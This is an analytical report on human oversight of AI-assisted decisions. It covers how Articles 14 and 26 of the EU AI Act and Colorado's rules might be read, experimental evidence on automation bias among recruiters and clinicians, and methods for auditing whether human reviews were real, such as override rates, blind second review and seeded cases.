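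No harmonised standard for human oversight exists yet. The Commission requested standards for the Act in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one that August, and the Omnibus cites the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The EU has since published one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its own compliance, so following it creates no presumption that the provider's product meets the human oversight requirement. The other requested standards are still in development.

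On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure more transparency in the drafting of AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters for oversight because the share of errors an overseer is allowed to miss is a policy choice as much as a technical one, and people outside the drafting committee will find it hard to contest a figure if they learn of it only at the end.

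The Commission must also issue guidelines, and the Omnibus lists Articles 14 and 26 among their subjects but sets no date for them. So far the Commission has published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 19 May, more than three months late. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk and that guidance on the compliance duties will follow. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have issued guidance on oversight.

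### Does Article 14 require oversight that works?

For now, lawyers have to argue from the words "can be effectively overseen", which support two readings. If the stress falls on "can be", the provider has to supply the means of oversight but is not responsible for how people use them. The word "enabled" in paragraph 4 supports this reading, as does the act's origin in product safety law, which regulates what a company sells. If the stress falls on "effectively", controls that rarely help anyone catch an error do not comply. The purpose of oversight in paragraph 2 supports this second reading, since controls cannot prevent harm if nobody uses them.

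To address automation bias, a provider could add a sentence to its manual warning users that they may rely too much on the ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification. They argue that it should require effective measures to make the bias less likely. A warning does make people aware of the bias, but the Act says "remain aware", and a person who read the warning during training in January may not remain aware of it when reviewing the two-hundredth CV in March. Even on a fairly literal reading, the provider probably has to do something while the person is working.

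Fink's commentary organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, working environment and understanding of the system. A provider can do much to help the overseer understand the system but has far less control over the other two. If the provider had to guarantee that oversight worked at every customer, it would be responsible for conditions largely outside its control.

The dispute also affects how an authority would test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may not show whether oversight works, and empirical tests, which are expensive and depend on context. A checklist can confirm that a system has an override button, but finding out whether anyone presses it at the right moment requires a trial with people. The paper also reports that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda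 and South Africa already have similar but less specific oversight requirements.

The better reading seems to lie between the two. A provider should have to show that reasonably competent staff can catch serious errors with its interface, at the workload its instructions assume. The provider can test the product for this in a trial before the sale. This duty need not make the provider responsible for each error that a customer's employee later misses. The main objection is cost, especially for a small provider that would have to repeat the trial after each redesign. The proportionality requirement partly answers this, since a tool that only sorts a list could justify a much smaller trial than one that sends rejections.

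### Who answers for an overseer's automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier also identify a mismatch between who has the legal duty concerning automation bias and who can affect it. Psychologists attribute the bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability for the result, and how the screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness of the bias on the provider alone, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Lawmakers discussed shifting more responsibility for oversight to deployers, but the final text of Article 14 does not do so.

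The act offers a way round this. Article 14 lets the provider identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. A provider that learned from its trials that people stop noticing errors when they review more than 15 CVs an hour could put that limit in the instructions. Article 26 also preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources, but for the purpose of "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom more naturally covers deciding which recruiter reads the CVs, and when, than ignoring the limit.

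Commercial pressure is a bigger obstacle. A ranking tool is harder to sell if its manual requires the customer to hire another recruiter than if it just recommends "adequate time". A provider worried about blame might instead set limits so strict that no customer could follow them, then cite the manual when something went wrong. A standard could prevent both vague advice and unworkable limits by setting the same workload test for all providers.

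The same company is sometimes both provider and deployer. According to Data Protection Report, an employer can become a provider by putting its own name on someone else's high-risk system or by creating a tool for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. It then has the design duties and also controls its staff's workload. It may get little help from the maker of the original software, because under the Omnibus the maker does not have to cooperate if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

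Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider pressed to reduce automation bias could comply by making its system present its outputs as doubtful, which would encourage overseers to overrule it too often. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people it decides about, such as a job applicant whom a recruiter wrongly moves down the list. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have deliberately chosen to tolerate some human error as long as people still make the decisions.

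A breach will be hard to prove, whoever has the duty. One wrong decision does not establish automation bias, and in many cases nobody knows what the right decision was. An employer, for example, never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and that they hold deployers to account as well as providers. This would keep a standard from going out of date, but where studies disagree, an auditor would have to decide which ones a provider should have followed. A standard that named particular tests would be easier to apply, even if it needed revising every few years.

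### Worked example: ranking 400 CVs

A provider brings a new CV-ranking tool to market in January 2028, so the exemption for existing systems does not apply. An employer in Lyon uses it to choose 20 people to interview from 400 applicants for a job as a logistics planner. The division of work might look like this:

| What overseers must be able to do | What the provider builds | What the employer arranges |
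|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool and notice faults | A list of known weaknesses, such as foreign qualifications; a flag on CVs that the tool could not read | Training on those weaknesses; regular checks on who ends up at the bottom |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the CV before the score | Enough time for each CV; a random sample of low-ranked ones |
| Interpret the ranking | The main reasons for each position; a warning when scores are too close to separate | Recruiters who know what the job involves |
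| Disregard or override the ranking | A button that moves an applicant up or down | Permission to use it without a manager's approval |
| Intervene or stop the tool | A pause that also holds back rejection emails | A named person who may use it, and a plan for working without the tool |

The provider instructs the employer to read the 40 highest-ranked CVs and a random 40 of the other 360. At four minutes each, this takes five hours and 20 minutes. The recruiters find that six of the 40 randomly chosen applicants are good enough to interview. If the sample is typical, about 54 of the 360 are good enough, though a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 25 to 105.

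Five of the six CVs have a gap of more than a year between jobs, and the provider's list of weaknesses does not mention gaps. Women are more likely to have taken time out to care for children, so the ranking may discriminate by sex. Five CVs are weak evidence, but Article 26 requires only a reason to consider that the tool *may* present a risk. The employer should pause using the tool and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority within days, without waiting for a statistical study.

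The recruiters put the six on the interview list. On the same estimate, about 48 equally good applicants remain among the 320 whose CVs nobody has read. Reading all 320 CVs would take more than 21 hours. Once the tool is suspended, the employer arguably can no longer use its ranking to reject these 320 applicants. But the employer could reply that the tool had produced the ranking before the suspension, and the act does not settle the point.

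If the employer takes the second view, one of the 48 may receive a rejection and ask for an explanation under Article 86. She could learn that she got no interview because the tool ranked her 212th. The AI Act would not entitle her to have anyone read her CV. For that, she would have to argue under Article 22 of the GDPR that no person had considered her application.

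## How well human reviewers catch errors

The recruiters in Lyon found the problem with career gaps because their instructions required them to read a random sample of low-ranked CVs. Most laws are less specific. They give a reviewer authority, training and information, on the assumption that the reviewer will then correct faulty outputs. Researchers test this assumption by planting errors in a system's advice, or by simulating a system with a known bias, and counting how often people correct the errors. They also have to check whether reviewers overrule correct outputs, because measures that make people more sceptical can make this more common.

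### Biased advice in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the situation Article 14 addresses. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for it in 2023. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

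Of the professionals, 460 chose alone, 474 saw grades from a "fair" tool that ignored sex and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" tool that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the other group followed the fair one. Professionals who chose alone favoured women. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair tool and turned into discrimination against women among those who used the generic tool. The generic tool also tilted choices against Italians.

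Neither group followed its tool closely. Even when the tool graded one applicant two points higher overall, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But a tool can change who gets hired even if its users mostly ignore it. For example, if professionals left alone would pick the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of one man and one woman, and the tool switched eight of those choices, the man would be picked in 56 pairs instead of 48.

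A University of Washington experiment found much closer agreement. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white men, two were equally qualified men of another race, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who rejected the fifth had to choose more candidates from one group than the other. The AI advice was simulated.

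Without advice, participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the advice recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Mildly biased advice, which recommended white candidates for these jobs 74% of the time, led participants to favour them 75% of the time. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even participants who rated the advice as poor shifted their choices substantially towards it when it strongly favoured non-white candidates.

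These participants had less reason to resist the advice than the European professionals did. The candidates were equally good, so participants could settle a hard choice quickly by following the advice, without picking a weaker candidate. The 90% figure is probably higher than it would be if the tool preferred an obviously weaker candidate. However, employers often choose between similar candidates, and each shortlist here was defensible on its own. A reviewer looking at one rejected applicant's file could not have detected the bias, because it appeared only in the totals.

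### When doctors receive wrong advice

Medical experiments can measure errors more directly because the correct diagnosis is usually known. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

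| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of the radiologists could see the image and had full authority to disagree. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level reached with no advice.

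Training in AI does not seem to be enough either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice was error-free. The trial cannot show whether the course helped a little, because every physician had taken it, but it does show that a substantial problem remained.

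There is stronger evidence that training in the subject helps reviewers catch errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast-cancer assessments, the odds of error for residents with more advanced training were less than a tenth of those for the others (odds ratio 0.09). But the study had only about 20 residents, who read text descriptions rather than images, so the true effect could be much smaller.

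Whether the AI's errors were planted or occurred naturally affects all these figures. A researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to an ordinary mammogram that most radiologists would have read correctly, whereas a working system tends to fail on difficult cases, where people fail too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help, and the displayed output was wrong in 120. The final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of those readings, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. Only the other 12 changed from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one, so counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it.

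So the AI misled these pathologists far less often than the number of matches suggests. They rarely made the system's errors worse, but they failed to catch most of them, which is less reassuring for a patient who depends on a reviewer to do so.

### Older records from practice

Records from several organisations show that staff approved nearly everything a system produced. These older cases involved simple scoring or matching software rather than current AI models.

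ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software checked whether the insurer covered each test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the process was a way to speed up payment for routine claims. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but the reported figure does not show how many refusals were wrong.

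In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers may change the estimate, but a 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they kept it in about 95% of cases. From 2014, employment offices in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Staff changed fewer than one profile in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

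Staff do sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault produced incorrect risk scores for some families reported to child welfare services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in a 2020 study that the staff who screened these reports were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The staff could notice that a score did not fit because they had other information about the family, whereas a Cigna doctor who never opened the file had no such information to compare.

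### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can leave people worse protected. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, and as a result, the policies let governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms by making them look acceptable without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the human reviewer.

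Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then have a chance to examine the proposal before the agency could go ahead.

His criticism is strongest against California's exemption for human involvement. If reviewers analyse every file and still reproduce the tool's bias, as the Washington participants did, the business keeps the exemption and the applicants get no opt-out or appeal. The criticism is weaker against the EU AI Act, because providers must meet separate requirements on data and accuracy whatever the overseer does. Colorado's right to review doesn't excuse deployers from any obligation, so it gives them little legal protection for using a bad tool, although a company may still advertise the right as reassurance.

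The second flaw also depends on what a government would do without an oversight rule. Green assumes that the rule helps agencies adopt tools they might otherwise have had to justify or abandon. When New York repealed the LOADinG Act's review duty, its agencies could keep using their software. That is only one state, but it suggests that the alternative to weak review may sometimes be no review, rather than the public process Green wants.

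One reply to the first flaw is that a low rate of changes in practice can mean either that reviewers are careless or that the system is usually right. If VioGén estimated the risk correctly in 95% of cases, officers who corrected only the other 5% would make no mistakes. The Polish figure is harder to defend this way, because changing fewer than one profile in 100 would be right only if the software sorted more than 99% of unemployed people correctly. That is hard to believe of software that relies on a questionnaire about their prospects.

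### What makes a review better

The other reply to Green is that people catch more errors under better conditions. Evidence supports some of the proposed conditions, but the effects are modest, and one common recommendation does not work quite as its supporters hope.

Reviewers who form their own view before seeing an AI system's output should be less drawn towards its answer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was correct, so the practice reduced the AI's influence without making them better at telling good advice from bad. It did not take noticeably longer.

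*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 70 clinicians were given up to six diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85% overall and those who worked alone first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI working alone scored about as well as either group. The trial therefore shows the effect of delaying good advice, but not which order is safer when the advice is bad.

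Everett and colleagues also noticed that clinicians could influence the AI. Its instructions were to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it was drawing on them. An employer that uses software to check a reviewer's reasoning may therefore get the reviewer's own opinion back and mistake it for independent confirmation.

The best evidence for any safeguard comes from a trial that tested giving reviewers a specific reason to doubt an AI's recommendation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a fairly recent model. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also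 saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. Each case rating was the average of ratings from three other language models.

Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues tested both cues together, so the trial does not show which one helped, but the case-specific signal seems more useful because it shows a physician where to look. General warnings did little to help the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. But the case-specific signal is also an automated output, and if all the models share a mistake, a green light could make a physician more confident in a wrong answer.

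Several laws rely on reviewers understanding why a system produced its output, but research on whether explanations help reviewers catch errors is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

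Explanations about bias may do better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people with no relevant expertise decide whether to grant parole. They worked alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. With the chart, their decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they worked alone. However, the researchers had balanced the recommendations to be fair, and adding the chart improved fairness only marginally, so much of the gain may have come from the recommendations. The bias figures in the chart were also random numbers rather than measurements of a real model.

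*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. So if a reviewer can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, the employer could make a simple improvement by requiring a paragraph for both. None of the experiments compared reviewers who had different amounts of time, so they give no basis for setting a minimum number of minutes per file.

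**Feedback.** Reviewers cannot learn from mistakes they never hear about. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained about this lack of feedback and wanted better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, and employers will rarely have such data on the applicants they rejected.

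### When the system is better than the reviewer

Human review was easier to justify when people were clearly better than software at difficult judgments. In some tasks they no longer are, so a reviewer who overrides the software may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Suppose a system decides 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, a reviewer working alone would get 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 23 cases, with the system right in 19 and the reviewer in four. A reviewer who overrides the system at every disagreement corrects four errors and adds 19, so accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. To improve on the system, the reviewer has to be right in more than half of the cases they override, which requires some way of recognising when the system is likely to be wrong.

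The lung pathology trial comes close to this situation. Its counts imply that the pathologists were right in about 83% of readings without the AI and 91% with it, while the AI's output was right in nearly 98%. After seeing the output, the pathologists reached the wrong diagnosis in about 460 readings. The AI was wrong in only 120, so at least 340 of those errors occurred when it was right. In this trial, failing to accept good advice reduced accuracy far more than accepting bad advice did.

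Other trials have found similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 study of 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnosis and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Access helped little, if at all, even though the model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

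How well reviewers catch errors also depends on their expertise. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical AI system on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. The system's first diagnosis was correct in 57% of cases, compared with 23% for residents, 35% for junior specialists and 66% for one senior specialist, whose lead over the system was not statistically significant. When five of the junior specialists reconsidered their diagnoses after reading the system's output, they corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors but sometimes adopted the system's mistakes. If a hospital assigned the review to residents because they are paid less, their overrides would probably reduce accuracy.

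A reviewer can still be useful when the system is more accurate on average, if the reviewer has evidence that the system never received. The Denver landlord's tool might predict missed rent better than any property manager across 1,000 applicants, but it did not take into account the renter's three years of bank statements, so the manager had the advantage on that file. HIIG, a German internet research institute, argues from a study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. This is convincing if the reviewer can learn more about the borrower, but the pathology results suggest that a reviewer with only the same ambiguous file may well do worse than the system.

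These laws also protect more than accuracy. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic hiring tool predicted performance correctly in 91% of cases and the fair one in about 85%, because sex and nationality were somewhat predictive of performance. A reviewer who disregarded applicants' sex would have made the predictions slightly less accurate but the decisions more lawful. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether an overseer is bound by the provider's idea of fairness. Until that question is settled, an employer and a provider could disagree about whether an override was an error.

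### The evidence for each legal requirement

The laws assemble meaningful review or oversight from separate elements. Researchers have tested some of these fairly directly and others not at all.

| Element | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Colorado, California, EU | Participants had it and still passed many errors; no experiment compared reviewers with and without it |
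| Training | Colorado, EU | Subject expertise gives partial protection; a 20-hour AI course left physicians vulnerable |
| Understanding the output and its limits | Colorado, California, EU | Mixed results for explanations |
| Awareness of automation bias | EU | A general warning about discrimination did not make professionals more sceptical; case-specific cues helped physicians |
| Looking at the underlying evidence | Colorado; in part, California | Radiologists had the images and often followed wrong ratings; no experiment withheld the evidence for comparison |
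| Reviewer independent of the first decision-maker and free from steering | Colorado's August draft | No experiment; interviews suggest that loyalty to the employer matters |
| Two people confirming a match separately | EU, for remote biometric identification | No experiment |

The laws should still give reviewers authority and access to the evidence, even though neither was enough in the experiments. Both make it possible for reviewers to correct errors, and the research is mostly about how often they do.

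In interviews, the human resources and banking professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Training would not change that, but rules protecting reviewers from steering and retaliation might make them more independent. However, the interviews involved only 13 volunteers, and nobody has tested whether such rules lead to more corrections.

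The largest gap in this evidence concerns appeals, the central mechanism of Colorado's act. In nearly all of these experiments, people worked through a series of cases with no complaint from anyone and no new documents. A reviewer under the Colorado act has one disputed file, with the applicant's account of what went wrong and perhaps evidence that the tool didn't use. The results for physicians who received case-specific cues, and for Allegheny staff who could compare a score with other information, give some reason to expect that such a reviewer would do better. Loyalty to the employer could have the opposite effect. None of the studies described here tested this by giving professionals a mixture of justified and unjustified appeals against a tool's refusals.

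## Testing whether a review was real

A deployer has to test its reviewers to learn how often they catch a wrong refusal on appeal, because it cannot look up the rate for similar reviewers. An outside auditor has the same problem and can usually see only the records the deployer kept.

Someone may also want to check whether a deployer has described its reviews accurately. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft included a sample letter in which a school tells a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision" on a scholarship. The draft required such letters to describe the reviewer's part accurately. If an employee had confirmed a batch of awards without opening the applications, the school would have difficulty defending the word "verified".

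### A check for each legal element

Each element of review or oversight suggests a record to look for. Some records prove that the reviewer could do the job or did it, while others prove only that the deployer completed a formality.

| Element | Laws that require it | Record that would show it | What the record proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Colorado, California, EU | A written delegation; reversals that took effect without a manager's approval | Delegation: form. Completed reversals: substance |
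| Training | Colorado, EU | Course content and attendance; scores on practice files | Attendance: form. Scores: some substance |
| Information about the output | Colorado, California, EU | The developer's instructions; a copy of the reviewer's screen | Form: access, but not understanding |
| Primary evidence | Colorado; California, as "other relevant information" | A log of opened documents; reasons that cite details from them | Log: form. Details: substance, if the reviewer wrote them |
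| Not defaulting to the output | Colorado; Arizona, for medical refusals; the EU asks only for awareness of the bias | A view recorded before seeing the output; results on seeded cases | Recorded view: substance, for that file. Seeded cases: substance, for the reviewer's habits |
| Independence | Colorado's August draft; EU, for biometric matches | Names of both decision-makers and their managers; targets and messages sent to reviewers | Names: form. Messages can prove steering but not its absence |
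| Time | No law sets a minimum; Colorado's adopted rules treat it as evidence on coverage; EU "support" may include it | Timestamps and daily caseloads | Can show that a review was impossible, but not that it happened |
| Ability to stop the system | EU; Texas, for public bodies | Dates of real stops; a timed drill | Substance for the control, but not whether anyone would use it |

It is still worth checking whether the reviewer was formally given the power to reverse a refusal. Without that power, the review fails under Colorado's act, however carefully the reviewer read the file. If the reviewer has the power on paper, the best test is to follow one reversal from the reviewer's decision to the signed lease and see whether anyone else had to approve it.

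Ordinary personnel files may not show who reviews AI outputs. Staney cites a survey of almost 5,000 workers in which 59% of those using several AI systems said that managing the systems had become a meaningful part of their job. Only 24% said that their job description or performance goals mentioned it. An employer that leaves this work out of those documents may have reviewers it never formally appointed, but Colorado's definition requires the deployer to designate the reviewer.

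A checklist can cover most of these formalities, but only a trial can show whether reviewers accept the output by default, because that habit is rarely visible in a single file.

### Records of what the reviewer considered

The Colorado General Assembly required deployers to keep "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after a decision. The act's examples are software version identifiers, changelogs and documents about changes made to reduce risks, none of which concern the reviewer. The general wording probably covers reviews too, since a deployer could hardly show that a review was proper without a record of it, but it lets the deployer decide what to record.

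The August draft was more specific. For each review, the deployer had to record:

- who the reviewer was, with their authority and training;
- the times of the review;
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer;
- the reviewer's access to information about the tool;
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output;
- a written justification.

A deployer could truthfully complete every item on this list except the justification, even if the reviewer had looked only at the score. The review in the draft's shop credit card example involved no underlying evidence, but its record would have no gaps.

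In a comment on the October draft, which Contestability summarises, Kerry Thornhill asks for records made at the time that show what the decision-maker *actually considered*. Thornhill presents this as an improvement to the rules and does not claim that the act already requires it. The timing matters because a deployer that writes its account after a complaint knows which documents the complaint mentions. But it is harder to record what a reviewer considered than what was available. If the form only has a box to tick beside each document, reviewers will tick them all. A better form would ask for one fact from each document and whether it counted for or against the applicant, which would add a few minutes to a review.

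The August list also left out two facts that an auditor would want: who made the original decision, which the draft's independence rule depends on, and whether the reviewer formed a view before seeing the score. If the software can hide the score until the reviewer asks for it, timestamps on the reviewer's provisional note and on the first display of the score would establish the second fact with almost no extra work.

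### Time, document logs and written reasons

Short review times, like those reported at Cigna, are good evidence that no real review took place. Long times are much weaker evidence that one did, because a reviewer can leave a file open during lunch. An auditor can at least compare a reviewer's total time with the length of the shift. If the times add up to 11 hours in a seven-hour shift, some files were open while the reviewer was doing something else.

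A minimum review time gives reviewers a reason to leave a finished file open until the time has passed. If an employer requires ten minutes, a cluster of reviews lasting just over ten minutes probably reflects the rule more than the time the files needed. Many employers already have timing data, but they collected it to make people faster. Staney writes that recruiting tracked how fast people worked but never how they did the work.

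A document log has a similar weakness. It can show that the reviewer never opened the two references attached to a request, which is close to conclusive if the request depended entirely on them. It cannot show that a reviewer who opened them read them, and someone who knows about the log can click through every attachment in a few seconds. The log also doesn't record some real work, such as calling a previous landlord or reading a printed copy of a document. Deployers should therefore treat an unopened document as a reason to ask questions.

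Written reasons are more informative if they are specific. In Thornhill's example, an applicant has four recorded months of relevant experience and the employer required 12. An applicant told this can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or what it inferred from the shortfall. "Insufficient employment history" gives the applicant nothing as definite to check. Thornhill also separates the factors that produced the tool's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. A reviewer whose reasons only repeat the tool's factors has probably deferred to the tool.

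Reviewers can get round a requirement for reasons by reusing the same paragraph. To detect this, an auditor can take 20 sets of reasons, remove the names and ask a colleague to match them to the files. The colleague won't be able to match reasons that would fit any file. However, this test no longer shows whether the reviewer read the file, because a language model can produce specific, well-written reasons from a file that nobody at the deployer has opened. Colorado's rules bar such help, but an auditor could not detect it from the text of the reasons. A conversation is harder to fake, so the auditor could ask the reviewer to talk through a case decided that week.

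Comparing these records is more useful than relying on any one of them. Reasons that quote a bank statement are weak evidence of a real review if the log shows that the reviewer never opened the statement. If a reviewer saves a paragraph of detailed reasons nine seconds after opening the file, the text almost certainly came from another source.

### Why the override rate fails

The *override rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is popular because any deployer can calculate it without knowing which decisions were right. For the same reason, it can't show whether reviewers changed the right outputs.

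Suppose a system produces 1,000 denials, of which 50 are wrong. Two reviewers each go through all 1,000 and overturn 40.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Denials overturned | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong denials corrected | 35 | 5 |
| Share of wrong denials caught | 70% | 10% |
| Correct denials overturned by mistake | 5 | 35 |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 20 | 80 |

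The two reviewers have the same override rate, but the first reduces the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 20 and the second increases it to 80. To tell them apart, the organisation needs to know what share of wrong denials each reviewer catches (70% and 10%) and what share of correct denials each overturns (about 0.5% and 3.7%).

If a deployer can reasonably estimate how often its system is wrong, the override rate puts an upper limit on the share of errors its reviewers are catching. When 5% of denials are wrong, a reviewer who overturns 1% of denials catches at most a fifth of the errors. A rate of zero over several thousand cases is therefore a serious warning, unless the system is almost perfect. But a plausible rate doesn't show that the reviews were real, because a deployer can produce one by asking reviewers to reverse a few low-stakes cases each month.

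Colorado's rules may encourage this. Under the August draft, a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful", so each of the second reviewer's 35 mistaken reversals would have counted as a sign of meaningful review. The adopted rules on coverage, as Staney describes them, also let an employer cite a decision that went against the output. Both provisions make sense for a single case, since a reviewer who reversed the software did not simply accept its answer. Over a year of cases, though, they would reward a reviewer for disagreeing at random.

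### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without knowing what the first reviewer concluded. For most purposes, the deployer should also hide the tool's output, or both reviewers may make the same mistake by following it.

Deployers tend to report how often two reviewers agree about the same denials, but the figure is misleading when most denials are correct. Two reviewers who never open a file and each reverse 4% of denials at random will agree on about 92% of them. The disagreements are more useful, but someone, usually a third person, has to work out which reviewer was right in each.

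Once the deployer has settled the right answers, it can use the overlap between the two reviewers' findings to estimate how many errors there were, including those both missed, without knowing the total beforehand. Suppose the first reviewer finds 35 wrong denials and the second, working independently, finds 30, of which 21 were also found by the first. If the errors are equally easy to see, the first reviewer catches about 70% of them, so the total number of wrong denials is about 50.

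The calculation overstates the catch rate if both reviewers miss the same kind of error. Suppose another 20 denials were wrong because the score ignored housing vouchers, and neither reviewer knew to look for that. The estimated catch rate would still be 70%, but the first reviewer would have caught only 35 of 70 errors. Colleagues who took the same training and follow the same policy are likely to miss the same errors, so at least some second reviewers should come from outside that group.

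This measure is easy to undermine. The first reviewer can leave notes in the file, or a manager can pick simple files for the second reading. Someone outside the team should draw the files at random after the first review is complete.

### What seeded cases can establish

With a seeded case, the tester doesn't have to work out the right answer afterward because they choose it in advance. The tester might take a closed application that deserved approval, attach an eviction record belonging to another person with the same name, and put it in the queue as a refusal. To test a review requested by an applicant, the tester would add a letter from the applicant. Airports similarly insert digital images of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

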